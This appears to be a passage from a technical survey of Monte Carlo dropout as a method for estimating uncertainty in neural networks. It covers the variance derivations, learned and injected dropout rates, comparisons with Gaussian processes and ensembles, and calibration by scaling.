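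$$w = \frac{\bar y}{K(1-p)+p}, \qquad \operatorname{Var} = \frac{K p(1-p)\,\bar y^2}{\big(K(1-p)+p\big)^2} \approx \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\bar y^2}{K} .$$

The approximation holds for large K. It is the same variance formula as for a single sum, with K equal contributions of ȳ/K. The formula contains neither the number of observations nor the noise in them. By contrast, the average of n independent measurements with noise variance σ² has a variance of σ²/n, and the variance of a Bayesian posterior with a weak prior would shrink at the same rate.

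Verdoja and Kyrki checked the formula with 500 weights and 3,200 observations that averaged 10, and estimated each variance from a million passes. The last column adds σ²/n for comparison:

| Dropout rate | Standard deviation of the noise | Variance from the formula | Measured variance | σ²/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.0003 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.0003 |
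| 0.5 | 10 | 0.199 | 0.249 | 0.031 |

Making the noise ten times larger raised the variance by less than a third, when it should have raised it a hundredfold. Changing the dropout rate affected the variance far more. Verdoja and Kyrki attribute the differences between the formula and the measurements to sampling, but a million passes would leave a sampling error of only about 0.1 percent. A more likely cause is that training on noisy values left the weights unequal, which increases the sum of their squares.

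The formula also makes the variance proportional to ȳ². If this model learned a room's temperature in kelvin (293) instead of degrees Celsius (20), its standard deviation would be about 15 times larger, although the change of units adds no uncertainty about the temperature. A bias term removes that problem, but it can also remove all of the spread. This happened when Verdoja and Kyrki trained a small nonlinear network on noisy values around a constant, because training set all the weights to zero and stored the constant in the final bias. Without the final bias, the spread was the same for every input and grew with the dropout rate. On noise-free curves, the spread followed the height of the curve.

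Most of these plots come from small networks without a final bias, so they don't show how strong the effect is in ordinary networks. Gal and Ghahramani's hyperbolic tangent networks, for instance, ended training with almost the same uncertainty at dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2. Verdoja and Kyrki expect the link between uncertainty and output size to weaken when nonlinear layers follow the last dropout layer, and suggest using dropout only in the inner layers if outputs vary widely.

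*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, shows that this insensitivity to the amount of data is more general. It proves that copying the whole training set any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, whatever the architecture, because training minimises the average loss plus a penalty on the weights, and copying the data does not change the average. The paper calls the lemma "somewhat contrived", since real data rarely arrive as exact copies. But an agent that has seen the same outcome a thousand times should be surer than one that has seen it once, and the lemma shows that dropout cannot produce this difference.

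Adjusting the weight decay for the amount of data does not make the spread shrink in the linear model. In Gal and Ghahramani's precision identity, weight decay is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so doubling the data halves the weight decay. Weaker weight decay lets w grow towards the value given above, so the spread rises slightly as data accumulate.

The spread can also rise with training time. In *Qualitative Analysis of Monte Carlo Dropout*, Seoh (2019) trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³. After 40 passes through the data, the network fitted poorly and its predictions had almost no spread. The spread grew with longer training. It also grew when Seoh raised the dropout rate to 0.5, but at 0.9 the predictions became nearly flat and the spread shrank. Both results fit the variance formula, which gives a small spread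 when the units contribute little to the output, even if the network has learned almost nothing.

### Learning the dropout rate

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept much of this criticism. They explain that with a fixed dropout rate, a network can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, but it also needs those weights to fit the data. They therefore let the rate fall as data accumulate.

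One way is to train the network at several rates and keep the one with the highest log-likelihood on validation data. This is expensive for large networks, especially if each layer can have its own rate, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of layers. It is also impractical for an agent that keeps collecting data, which would have to start training again each time. Concrete dropout instead learns the rates along with the weights. For each layer, it adds to the average loss

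$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{l^2(1-p)}{2}\,\|M\|^2 - K\,H(p)\right], \qquad H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p),$$

where K is now the number of units that the layer's mask covers. The first term is the familiar weight penalty. The second comes from the same divergence between q and the prior, but ordinary dropout can ignore it because it is constant when p is fixed.

H(p) is largest at p = 0.5, so this term pushes the rate towards one half. The loss pushes it towards zero, because missing units make the training data harder to fit. The balance depends on K/N, the number of units divided by the number of training examples. With 1,024 units, K/N is about 100 for ten examples and about 0.1 for 10,000. The learned rate therefore rises with the size of the network and falls with the size of the dataset.

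Training adjusts p by following a gradient, but the entries of a mask jump between 0 and 1, so a small change in p usually changes nothing. Concrete dropout smooths the jump. It draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculates

$$z = \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right),$$

then multiplies the activation by 1 − z and rescales it. Here t is a small constant, 0.1 in their code. At a rate of 0.2, u = 0.5 gives a z of about 0.000001 and keeps the unit, while u = 0.85 gives 0.97 and nearly removes it. Values of u close to 0.8 remove part of the unit, and these partial removals provide the gradient.

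The method behaved as intended on points from a straight line with noise of standard deviation 1. As Gal and colleagues increased the dataset from 10 to 10,000 points, the epistemic uncertainty fell, the estimated noise approached 1, and the learned dropout rates went from nearly 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. Those rates are still high for 10,000 points on a line. A thousand times more data should make the estimated slope about 32 times more precise, but lowering the rate from 0.5 to 0.2 in a single sum with fixed weights only halves the sum's standard deviation. Any larger fall in the network's uncertainty would have to come from changes in the weights.

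The regression benchmarks gave mixed results. These are test log-likelihoods, where higher is better, for the five datasets from the earlier table. Gal and colleagues compared their method with hand-tuned dropout and with a deep Gaussian process fitted directly:

| Dataset | Hand-tuned rate | Learned rate | Deep Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | −2.34 ± 0.03 | −2.35 ± 0.05 | −2.17 ± 0.10 |
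| Concrete strength | −2.82 ± 0.02 | −3.12 ± 0.07 | −2.61 ± 0.02 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 1.10 ± 0.00 | 1.24 ± 0.00 | 1.79 ± 0.02 |
| Protein structure | −2.70 ± 0.00 | −2.81 ± 0.00 | −2.11 ± 0.04 |
| Yacht hydrodynamics | −1.37 ± 0.02 | −0.77 ± 0.06 | −0.99 ± 0.07 |

The hand-tuned dropout rate scored higher than the learned rate on five of the nine datasets and lower on the other four, while the deep Gaussian process had the best score on six. The learned version ranked last on average without a final step that re-estimated the noise with the other parameters held fixed. Learning the rate avoids a manual search for it but doesn't reliably improve the uncertainty estimates.

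The proof that the best dropout rate reaches zero with unlimited data covers only linear regression. In *Deep Insights*, a chapter of his 2016 doctoral thesis, Gal shows that with one input, the error left after fitting tends to a − (1 − p)b²/s, where p is the dropout rate and a, b and s are fixed averages of the data. This error grows with p, so the best rate is zero. For deep networks, Osband and colleagues note that concrete dropout has no guarantee of how quickly the approximation improves or how far it remains from exact Bayesian inference.

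With limited data, using the training objective to choose the dropout rate can even lead to worse predictions. Gal trained networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units at several fixed rates. When he set the precision τ to 20 or 50, networks with better values of the Bayesian objective also predicted better. At a precision of 10, which assumes more noise, the objective was better at a rate of 0.5 than without dropout, although the network without dropout predicted better. The mismatch disappeared with a thousand times more data. He suggests that the prior may dominate when a network is large compared with its dataset.

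### A divergence that is not defined

A different criticism concerns the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, point out that it isn't defined for dropout, because q puts all its probability on exact values to which the posterior gives a probability of zero. (Ghahramani also co-wrote the paper that proposed the Bayesian reading.)

Besides Gal and Ghahramani's repair, which swaps the exact values for very narrow normal distributions, Gal's thesis offers one that leaves q alone and restricts the prior to the finite set of numbers a computer can represent. Hron and colleagues prove that the two repairs lead to the same place. As the normal distributions narrow, or the grid of numbers becomes finer, the divergence grows without limit, but subtracting a constant that doesn't depend on the learned weights leaves a finite quantity:

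$$\mathrm{QKL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{q}{p}\right],$$

where q stands for probabilities of individual values and p for the smooth density of the prior. They call it the quasi-KL divergence. Its gradient with respect to the weights is the one that dropout training already follows, so their result repairs the derivation and changes nothing about the trained network.

Unlike the original divergence, the quasi-KL divergence can be negative, and the objective built on it no longer gives a lower bound on the probability of the data under the model. Users of variational inference often rely on that bound to choose settings of the prior, such as the length-scale l. With dropout, using the objective this way can be misleading, which may explain why people have to choose these settings by validation error. Hron and colleagues think the main open question is still whether minimising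 the quasi-KL divergence gives a sensible approximation of the posterior. Their one worked example is encouraging but simple. If q must lie on a line through a two-dimensional normal distribution, the best line follows the direction of greatest variance.

According to the same paper, variational Gaussian dropout has a more serious problem. This method multiplies activations by normally distributed noise and uses a prior that isn't a valid probability distribution, so the resulting posterior is generally not valid either. The Monte Carlo dropout described here doesn't have this problem because it uses a normal prior.

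Le Folgoc and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to the shape of the approximation. According to Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Le Folgoc and colleagues conclude that the method is a non-Bayesian approximation that introduces a prior favouring sparse weights, meaning weights that are often exactly zero. For example, if the data strongly indicate that a weight is near 2, its posterior is a narrow bell curve around 2. Dropout at a rate of 0.2 still gives a fifth of the probability to zero, and more data will not change that while the rate is fixed.

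Gal anticipated part of this objection in *Deep Insights*. He uses a spike-and-slab prior, in which some weights are exactly zero and the others follow a wide normal distribution. The approximate posterior he derives also sets whole groups of weights to zero at random, much as dropout does. But the probability of removal then depends on the data and on the size of the weights, so the argument supports a method similar to dropout more than it supports dropout with a rate chosen by hand.

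### Gaps between clusters of data

Suppose a network has seen data in two separate regions and must predict for an input halfway between them. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that with one hidden layer of ReLU units, Monte Carlo dropout cannot be more uncertain at the midpoint than at both of the regions. The proof needs little beyond the variance of a sum. Let aᵢ(x) be the total that unit i receives for input x, and vᵢ the weight from that unit to the output. If dropout applies to the hidden units but not to the inputs, then

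$$\operatorname{Var}\big(f(x)\big) = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i v_i^2 \,\operatorname{ReLU}\big(a_i(x)\big)^2 .$$

Along a straight line between two inputs, each aᵢ changes at a constant rate. The square of its ReLU is therefore zero on one side of some point and a rising parabola on the other. This curve is convex, meaning it never bends downward. A sum of convex curves is also convex, so between the two inputs the sum never exceeds the larger of its values at those inputs.

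For example, take two hidden units with activations ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), outgoing weights of 1, and a dropout rate of 0.5. The variance of the output is x². The standard deviation is therefore 1 at the inputs −1 and 1, and zero halfway between them, where there may be no data.

The result holds for any prior, training procedure or layer width. Learning the dropout rate p doesn't help, since p only scales the whole variance curve. To confirm this, Foong and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden units directly to match a target variance with a bump in the middle. Its closest fit was an almost constant variance.

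Exact Bayesian linear regression also has a convex variance, so a convex variance alone does not show that the dropout approximation is at fault. On two clusters of points, Foong and colleagues compared Monte Carlo dropout with two references: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that draws samples from the posterior itself, and the Gaussian process that the network approaches as its hidden layer becomes infinitely wide. The two references gave almost indistinguishable results, with much more uncertainty between the clusters than near the data. Monte Carlo dropout was as confident between the clusters as at them, so the missing uncertainty came from the approximation, not from the network or the prior.

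Deeper networks can avoid the theoretical limit. Foong and colleagues prove that with two hidden layers and no dropout on the inputs, some network can match any continuous mean and any continuous, non-negative variance arbitrarily closely over a bounded region. They prove only that such a network exists, and in their experiments ordinary training of deeper networks could still produce similar failures. This fits Gal and Ghahramani's solar irradiance test, where the spread grew over the gaps but not by enough.

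Dropout on the inputs makes the spread a worse measure of what the model does not know, whatever the network's depth. Suppose a network has a single input and an input dropout rate of 0.1. In a tenth of the passes the input becomes zero, so the average output over those passes is the same number for every x. If the right predictions for two inputs are 0 and 1, that number is at least 0.5 away from one of them. The prediction for that input therefore has a variance of at least 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, or a standard deviation of at least about 0.16, however much data the network has seen there. With 784 pixels, the chance of losing all the inputs together is negligible. But small tables of measurements may have only a few inputs, and Gal and Ghahramani's derivation calls for dropout before every layer of weights, including the first. The regression benchmarks in *Concrete Dropout* avoided this problem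 because the learned dropout rate on the inputs always fell to practically zero.

### Comparisons with Gaussian processes, Bayesian networks and ensembles

Djupskås and colleagues tested interpolation and extrapolation on functions they knew exactly. Each function was a sine wave plus a random quadratic, with inputs from −1.3 to 1.3 and no training data between −0.5 and 0.5. They used 15, 50 or 150 training points and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.2.

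The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.15 on both. It was compared with a Gaussian process whose kernel makes nearby inputs strongly correlated, and with a Bayesian neural network with two hidden layers of hyperbolic tangent units. The Bayesian network's weights were sampled from the posterior with a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

With more training points, the Gaussian process, the Bayesian network and the dropout network all came closer to the true function. The first two were more uncertain in the gap between data points and beyond the ends of the data, but the band around the dropout predictions had nearly the same width everywhere. Raising the noise widened this band everywhere. Retraining the dropout network from four random starting points gave visibly different average predictions, with squared errors from 0.14 to 0.33, but the same evenly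 wide band each time.

One test used a two-dimensional function with ripples in a circular region that was left out of the training data. The Gaussian process needed 500 training points to fit the function outside this region, and the dropout network needed 10,000 to reach a similar fit. Inside the region, the Gaussian process became more uncertain, but the dropout network made large errors with no change in the spread of its predictions. A user who relied on that spread would not have been alerted to the errors.

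These results are good evidence against trusting the method by default, but they don't show that it always fails. The networks were small and kept one dropout rate throughout. In *Deep Insights*, Gal advises using more parameters than the task seems to need, because a larger network can fit the data in more ways, so its predictions can vary more away from the data. The Gaussian process also had an advantage in this kind of test, since its kernel builds in the assumption that uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Djupskås and colleagues softened their conclusion between the preprint and the version published in 2026, where they write that the estimates "may not be as reliable" as those of traditional Bayesian methods.

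Their most useful result may be that pooling the predictions of dropout networks trained from different random starting points did raise the uncertainty in the gap and beyond the data. Pooling networks trained without dropout matched the Bayesian methods even more closely. This is the idea behind a deep ensemble, which trains several networks separately and uses their disagreement as the uncertainty. Masks compare versions of one network that share the same trained weights, while separate training runs can produce quite different functions, which differ most where no data constrain them. A deep ensemble needs a full training run for each member, whereas Monte Carlo dropout needs only one.

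Ensembles can also understate uncertainty. Osband and colleagues point out that if an agent has never received a reward, all its networks may learn to predict zero everywhere, and so agree even about places the agent hasn't visited. To prevent this, they add a different random function to each network, keep that function fixed during training, and train the network so that the sum fits the data. The members then agree where data are plentiful but still differ elsewhere. For linear models with normally distributed noise, this procedure produces exact samples from the posterior if each member also trains on its own noisy copy of the data.

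### A poor posterior can still give a useful score

The exact posterior, which all these comparisons treat as the target, isn't always the best predictor. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) reports that deep networks predicted better after "cooling", which concentrates the posterior around the weights that fit best. The blog post *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* (2020) describes simulated linear regressions in which a variational approximation predicted better than the exact posterior.

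Exact Bayesian inference can also go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues trace one failure to inputs that carry redundant information in the training data. For example, if a pixel is black in every training image, the data don't constrain its weights, so they vary as much under the posterior as under the prior. If the pixel lights up in a new image, those random weights add noise to the prediction. Several approximate methods don't have this problem. A gap between Monte Carlo dropout and the exact posterior is therefore a reason to test dropout on the task at hand, but not enough reason to reject it.

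How much the objections matter depends on what the user does with the spread. One common use is to rank predictions and send the most uncertain to a person. Multiplying every standard deviation by the same factor does not change the ranking, so spreads that are all ten times too large can still put the likely errors at the top. In a single sum with fixed weights, changing the dropout rate rescales every spread in this way, so the ranking stays the same.

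The link between spread and output size is more harmful to a ranking of predictions by uncertainty. If the standard deviation is always 5 percent of the prediction, a prediction of 100 ranks as more uncertain than a prediction of 10, even if the network has seen thousands of examples near 100 and none near 10. On a regression task, it is therefore worth checking whether the spread identifies errors any better than the size of the prediction does.

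Calibration is a stricter requirement than ranking predictions by uncertainty. Among answers given with 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent should be right, and a 95 percent interval should contain the true value about 95 percent of the time. If the standard deviations are all wrong by the same factor, a user can correct them by multiplying by a constant chosen on validation data. But this doesn't fix an uncertainty band that has the same width everywhere, because making it wide enough for a gap in the training data makes it too wide near the data.

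*Concrete Dropout* contains a result in favour of the method on a realistic task, labelling every pixel in photographs of road scenes. The score is intersection over union, the overlap between the predicted and true regions as a percentage of their combined area:

| Network | One pass, dropout off | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without dropout | 65.8 | – |
| Trained at a rate of 0.2 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
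| Trained with learned rates | 67.2 | 67.4 |

Most of the improvement came from training with dropout, and averaging over masks added only 0.1 or 0.2 points. The benefit for uncertainty was clearer, because the network with learned rates was better calibrated than the baselines. But this test used road scenes from the same collection as the training images, so it doesn't show whether the confidence would stay accurate in unfamiliar surroundings.

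How well the spread identifies unfamiliar inputs depends on where they lie relative to the training data. A ReLU network's spread can grow without limit beyond the edge of the data, so the method can look convincing in tests of extrapolation. The same network's spread may stay small for an input in a gap within the data. Foong and colleagues acknowledge that Monte Carlo dropout has worked in active learning, which selects the examples with the most uncertain predictions for labelling. But in their own case study, on a real dataset where uncertainty between clusters was important, exact inference led to considerably more useful selections, and that advantage disappeared with Monte Carlo dropout.

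## What is the difference between keeping dropout on and changing its rate?

A user who leaves dropout on after training must still choose a rate, and can even add dropout to a network that never had it. This gives four settings:

| Setting | Question | Quantity to read | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout off | What does the network predict? | One output per input | A single pass closely approximates the average over the thinned networks |
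| On, at the training rate | How uncertain is this prediction? | Average and spread for each input | The Bayesian derivation, as far as it holds |
| On, at another rate | How uncertain is this prediction, or how many missing units can the network tolerate? | Spread for each input, or average accuracy or loss over a test set | For the spread, a check on held-out data. For the average, the measurement itself |
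| On, in a network trained without dropout | The same two questions | The same two quantities | The same, but the weights never adapted to missing units |

A robustness test measures how well a network performs with units missing, which doesn't require a theory of uncertainty. If accuracy halves when a fifth of the units are dropped, that result describes the network at that dropout rate. But a user who uses the spread of predictions to judge how wrong a prediction might be needs a reason to think that the spread is related to the error.

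Monte Carlo dropout also makes two changes at once, adding noise to every pass and then averaging the passes. *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) separates them by comparing dropout off, a single noisy pass and an average of several noisy passes under otherwise identical conditions. Any difference between the last two comes from averaging. The comparison also includes temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant. This changes the network's confidence but not how it ranks the images, so it shows how much calibration can improve without dropout.

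### What a new rate does to the Bayesian argument

Training fits Gal and Ghahramani's approximate posterior q at one dropout rate. Drawing masks at another rate means sampling from a different distribution, which training never fitted to the posterior. *Characterizing Monte Carlo Dropout to Quantify Uncertainty in Trained Neural Networks* (Luna, Luna and Figueiredo, 2025) points out that Gal and Ghahramani never explicitly require the same rate at test time. However, their derivation largely implies it, because its predictions average over the fitted q.

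The weights also can't adapt to a rate that changes after training. With the weights fixed, raising the rate from 0.5 to 0.9 triples the standard deviation of a single sum, so a user can get almost any amount of uncertainty by choosing the rate.

Keeping the training rate doesn't guarantee a correct spread of predictions either, because that rate is itself an arbitrary choice, as *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* points out. The spread needs to be checked on held-out data whether the rate is kept or changed, but at a new rate that check is the only justification for the spread.

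A simple adjustment can correct the size of the spread. In *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025), the intervals from Monte Carlo dropout had calibration errors of 0.104 and 0.130 on two simulated datasets. A conformal adjustment, which resizes the intervals until they contain the required share of held-out examples, reduced these errors to 0.005 and 0.022. But resizing all the intervals by the same factor can't improve their ranking. On the dataset where test inputs differed most from the training data, the rank correlation between variance and error was 0.83 for an ensemble of five networks. For Monte Carlo dropout, it was between about 0.21 and 0.45 on all the datasets.

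### A housing-price network at nine rates

Luna and colleagues tested how the dropout rate affects a network that predicts median house values in California districts. The network had five hidden layers of 1,000 to 2,000 ReLU units, and they trained it on 17,000 districts at a dropout rate of 0.5. They then kept the weights fixed and ran it on 3,000 other districts at rates from 0.1 to 0.9, with 25, 100 or 1,000 passes for each.

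The error of the average prediction was lowest at rates of about 0.4 to 0.6, where it was below the error with dropout off. Above 0.6 it rose, and it eventually exceeded the error with dropout off. Coverage, the share of true values inside the 95 percent intervals, kept rising with the rate until it reached 1. Luna and colleagues also give results for four districts, shown here in thousands of dollars as the average of 100 passes plus or minus one standard deviation:

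| True value | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.5 | Rate 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 181 ± 25 | 156 ± 47 | 172 ± 74 |
| 178 | 111 ± 10 | 158 ± 33 | 214 ± 120 |
| 178 | 121 ± 8 | 147 ± 32 | 197 ± 101 |
| 500 | 210 ± 29 | 266 ± 65 | 296 ± 156 |

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on each side of the average. It contains the true value in none of the four districts at a dropout rate of 0.1, in two at 0.5 and in all four at 0.8.

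Changing the rate changes the averages as well as the standard deviations. This is probably because noise raises the average output of a ReLU, and the later layers were trained with the noise that a rate of 0.5 produces. A different amount of noise then shifts the prediction away from what the network was trained to output. In a classifier, the same logit may still be largest after such a shift, but in regression the shift directly affects the error. If this explanation is right, the error should be lowest near the training rate, whatever that rate is. Luna and colleagues trained at only one rate, so their results can't show whether the best evaluation rate depends on the training rate.

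### Why wide intervals are not enough

Any interval contains the true value if it is wide enough. At a rate of 0.8, the interval for one district worth $178,000 runs from −$21,000 to $449,000, which includes negative house prices. At the highest rates, some intervals are more than $800,000 wide. Giving every district the interval from $0 to $500,000 would also achieve high coverage, without using a network. A 95 percent interval should miss the true value 5 percent of the time, so coverage close to 1 is a sign that the intervals are too wide.

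A dropout rate can give higher coverage but rank the errors worse. At a rate of 0.1, no interval contains the true value, yet the four standard deviations are in the same order as the four errors. At 0.8, every interval contains the true value, but the district with the second-largest error has the smallest standard deviation. Four districts are too few to show which rate ranks errors better in general, but they are enough to show that changing the rate in a deep network can change how the inputs rank by standard deviation. This doesn't happen in a single sum with fixed weights.

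These intervals also leave out the noise in the data, the 1/τ term in Gal and Ghahramani's formula, so even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would give intervals that contain fewer than 95 percent of the observed prices. If a user raises the dropout rate until coverage reaches 95 percent, the added noise from the masks makes up for the missing data noise, and the spread no longer measures epistemic uncertainty alone.

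The log-likelihood is a fairer score than coverage because it also penalises excessive width. For a normal distribution, with the sign reversed and a constant left out, its value for one example is

$$\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\hat\sigma^2 ,$$

where y is the true value, ŷ the average prediction and σ̂ the standard deviation. Lower is better. If the prediction is off by 10, the score is 2.8 for a standard deviation of 10, 4.6 for a standard deviation of 100, and 50 for a standard deviation of 1. The best standard deviation equals the error, and one that is ten times too small costs far more than one that is ten times too large.

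### Adding dropout to a finished network

According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), a user can apply Monte Carlo dropout to an existing network "simply by enabling dropout at inference". In *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2019), Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza had already done this with networks trained without dropout. They argue that a large network's predictions barely change when some units are missing if it has seen similar examples often, because it stores redundant representations of them, and that its predictions for rare examples vary more because they lack this redundancy.

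Their procedure inserts dropout layers into the trained network, tries 20 rates on a logarithmic scale and keeps the one with the lowest negative log-likelihood on labelled data. They also present a lemma stating that this rate brings the weight distribution as close as possible to the posterior. The proof treats matching the right predictions as equivalent to matching the right weights, but quite different weight distributions can produce the same predictions. The rate that best fits the labelled data therefore may not be the one that brings the weight distribution closest to the posterior.

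Loquercio and colleagues compared their method with Monte Carlo dropout in networks trained with dropout. In the table, "error" is the root-mean-square error for steering and the average distance between predicted and true motion for moving objects. Lower is better in every column:

| Task | Error, trained with dropout | Error, dropout added later | Negative log-likelihood, trained with dropout | Negative log-likelihood, dropout added later |
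|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering angle of a car | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.72 | −1.0 |
| Future motion of an object | 5.99 | 5.91 | 6.96 | 4.07 |
| Object recognition (CIFAR-10) | 6.8% | 6.0% | 4.79 | 2.65 |

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding dropout later, because Loquercio and colleagues' method also passes an estimate of sensor noise through the network and adds the resulting variance. Their likelihoods may be better mainly because of this added variance.

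The combined estimate can help with decisions. In a test with a simulated drone, a network predicted corrections to the drone's flight model, and the controller ignored any correction whose uncertainty exceeded five times the average. This reduced the tracking error from 0.255 to 0.234 on a figure-eight course that was not in the training data, but only from 0.086 to 0.084 on a circular course.

Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023), in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, call this approach injected dropout. They call the usual method, which uses dropout both during and after training, embedded dropout. Their comparison, which covers only regression, shows why injected dropout requires more than turning dropout on.

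The main difficulty is that few rates work. At high rates, the predictions deteriorate quickly because the weights never adapted to missing units. At very low rates, the predictions stay accurate but hardly vary, so the negative log-likelihood becomes very large. In a single sum with fixed weights, the standard deviation at a rate of 0.001 is about 32 times smaller than at 0.5. With 50 hidden units and a rate of 0.001, about 95 percent of the masks remove no units, so only about 5 percent of passes can differ from the rest.

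The range of usable rates also depends on the network and the task. Ledda and colleagues tried rates up to 0.5 on small networks, but in networks that count people in crowds these rates made the error grow exponentially, so they had to keep the rate between 0.001 and 0.01. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025), the best rates on validation data were mostly between 0.5 and 1, although the optimum was rarely clear and the improvement in calibration was almost never significant. Users therefore have to choose the rate again for each network and dataset. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) chooses among three rates using 100 examples, then tests the chosen rate on separate examples. The chosen rates generally worked well in these tests but differed between models and datasets.

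### Correcting the size of the spread

Ledda and colleagues make more rates usable by multiplying every variance by a constant C, which they choose on validation data. Write εₙ for the error on validation example n and σ̂ₙ² for the variance of its predictions across masks. With a scale factor c, the average negative log-likelihood is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\frac{\varepsilon_n^2}{2c\,\hat\sigma_n^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\big(c\,\hat\sigma_n^2\big)\right].$$

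Setting its derivative with respect to c to zero gives the best factor:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\varepsilon_n^2}{\hat\sigma_n^2} .$$

C is the average ratio of squared error to variance. If C is 25, the errors are roughly five times as large as the standard deviations, so each standard deviation has to be multiplied by five. A value below 1 means the standard deviations were too large. Ledda and colleagues calculate C separately for each dropout rate and then choose the rate with the lowest negative log-likelihood after scaling.

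Putting C back into the formula shows what this choice rewards. With rₙ for the ratio of squared error to variance, the score becomes

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\log \varepsilon_n^2 + \left(\log C - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\log r_n\right)\right].$$

The sum over log εₙ² depends only on how accurate the predictions are. The difference in the round brackets is zero if the variance is proportional to the squared error on every example, and positive otherwise. The overall size of the spread no longer affects the result, so a network with a very low dropout rate is not penalized for having a small spread if that spread follows the errors closely.

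For the four California districts, the negative log-likelihood at a rate of 0.1 is 31.4, with prices in thousands of dollars. C is about 57, so scaling multiplies each standard deviation by 7.6 and lowers the score to 5.3. At a rate of 0.8, the score is 5.3 with or without scaling. The predictions are less accurate at 0.1 than at 0.8, but their spread follows the errors much better. This calculation fits and scores C on the same four districts, so it illustrates the formula but doesn't show which rate would work better on new ones. The scaled intervals at 0.1 would still include negative prices, because errors of this size require wide intervals.

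### Likelihood against calibration

The factor with the best likelihood, C, can give poorly calibrated intervals. C is an average of the ratios of squared error to variance, so a few examples with a very small variance can dominate it. Suppose the standard deviation matches the error on 99 examples but is a hundred times too small on one. The ratio is 1 for each of the 99 and 10,000 for the last, so C is about 101. Multiplying every variance by C then makes the standard deviations of the 99 examples about ten times too large.

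To measure calibration, Ledda and colleagues compare the confidence level of the intervals with the share of true values they contain, and average the absolute difference over many levels. This miscalibration area is 0 for perfect calibration and reaches 0.5 if the intervals contain every true value or none. They then adjust C until the signed differences average to zero, which gives the relaxed factor. This factor doesn't guarantee good calibration, because intervals that contain too many true values at one level can cancel out intervals that contain too few at another.

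The first experiments used eight regression datasets commonly used to test uncertainty estimates, including the Boston housing and concrete data. The networks had one hidden layer of 50 units, or 100 for the protein data, and Ledda and colleagues tried 15 dropout rates from 0.001 to 0.5. Without scaling, the negative log-likelihood was very poor at the lowest rates on almost all the datasets. Scaling mostly fixed this and made the results less sensitive to the rate. Injected dropout was more accurate than embedded dropout on average and had better likelihoods after scaling.

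This comparison favours injected dropout because the networks were small. Training them with dropout left them unable to fit the data well, and their errors grew with the dropout rate, so embedded dropout started from worse predictions, as Ledda and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that, at some rates, embedded dropout was calibrated at least as well without scaling as with it. This happened less often with injected dropout.

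The second set of experiments used five crowd-counting benchmarks made from surveillance camera footage. The network estimates the density of people at each pixel, and these densities sum to the count. As the dropout rate increased from 0.001 to 0.01, the error rose on three benchmarks and fell on the other two. At higher rates, it rose on those two as well. Scaling greatly improved the likelihood but left a miscalibration area above 0.3 in most cases. The relaxed factor brought the intervals much closer to perfect calibration but slightly worsened the likelihood.

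Ledda and colleagues tested only injected dropout on the crowd benchmarks, so their evidence that it can compete with embedded dropout comes only from the small networks. The crowd experiments show that injected dropout can produce usable intervals in a large convolutional network after careful scaling. Ledda and colleagues also noticed that places where the network wrongly detected people often had low estimated density and high uncertainty. A system could use this pattern to remove false detections, but they show only examples and don't test such a rule.

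Another limitation of a single multiplier is that it has to cover both uncertainty about the weights and noise in the data, but the noise doesn't shrink where the masks agree. If the variance across masks is nearly zero for some input, multiplying it by 57 leaves it nearly zero. Adding a constant variance, as Gal and Ghahramani's formula does, avoids this problem.

### A separate rate for every layer and input

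Ledda and colleagues used one rate throughout the network, although layers can differ in how much noise they tolerate. Concrete dropout learns a rate for each layer during training. Zeevi, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-In*, a paper for the 2025 CVPR conference on computer vision, instead set the rates after training, separately for each layer and each input. Their method needs no labels and works through the layers in order:

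1. Apply dropout to the layer's activations at the current rate.
2. Estimate how much information about the network's input remains in the activations, and compare it with the amount without dropout.
3. Lower the rate if the share of information lost is above a threshold ε, and raise it otherwise.
4. Stop when the loss is within 0.01 of ε or after 30 attempts, then move to the next layer.

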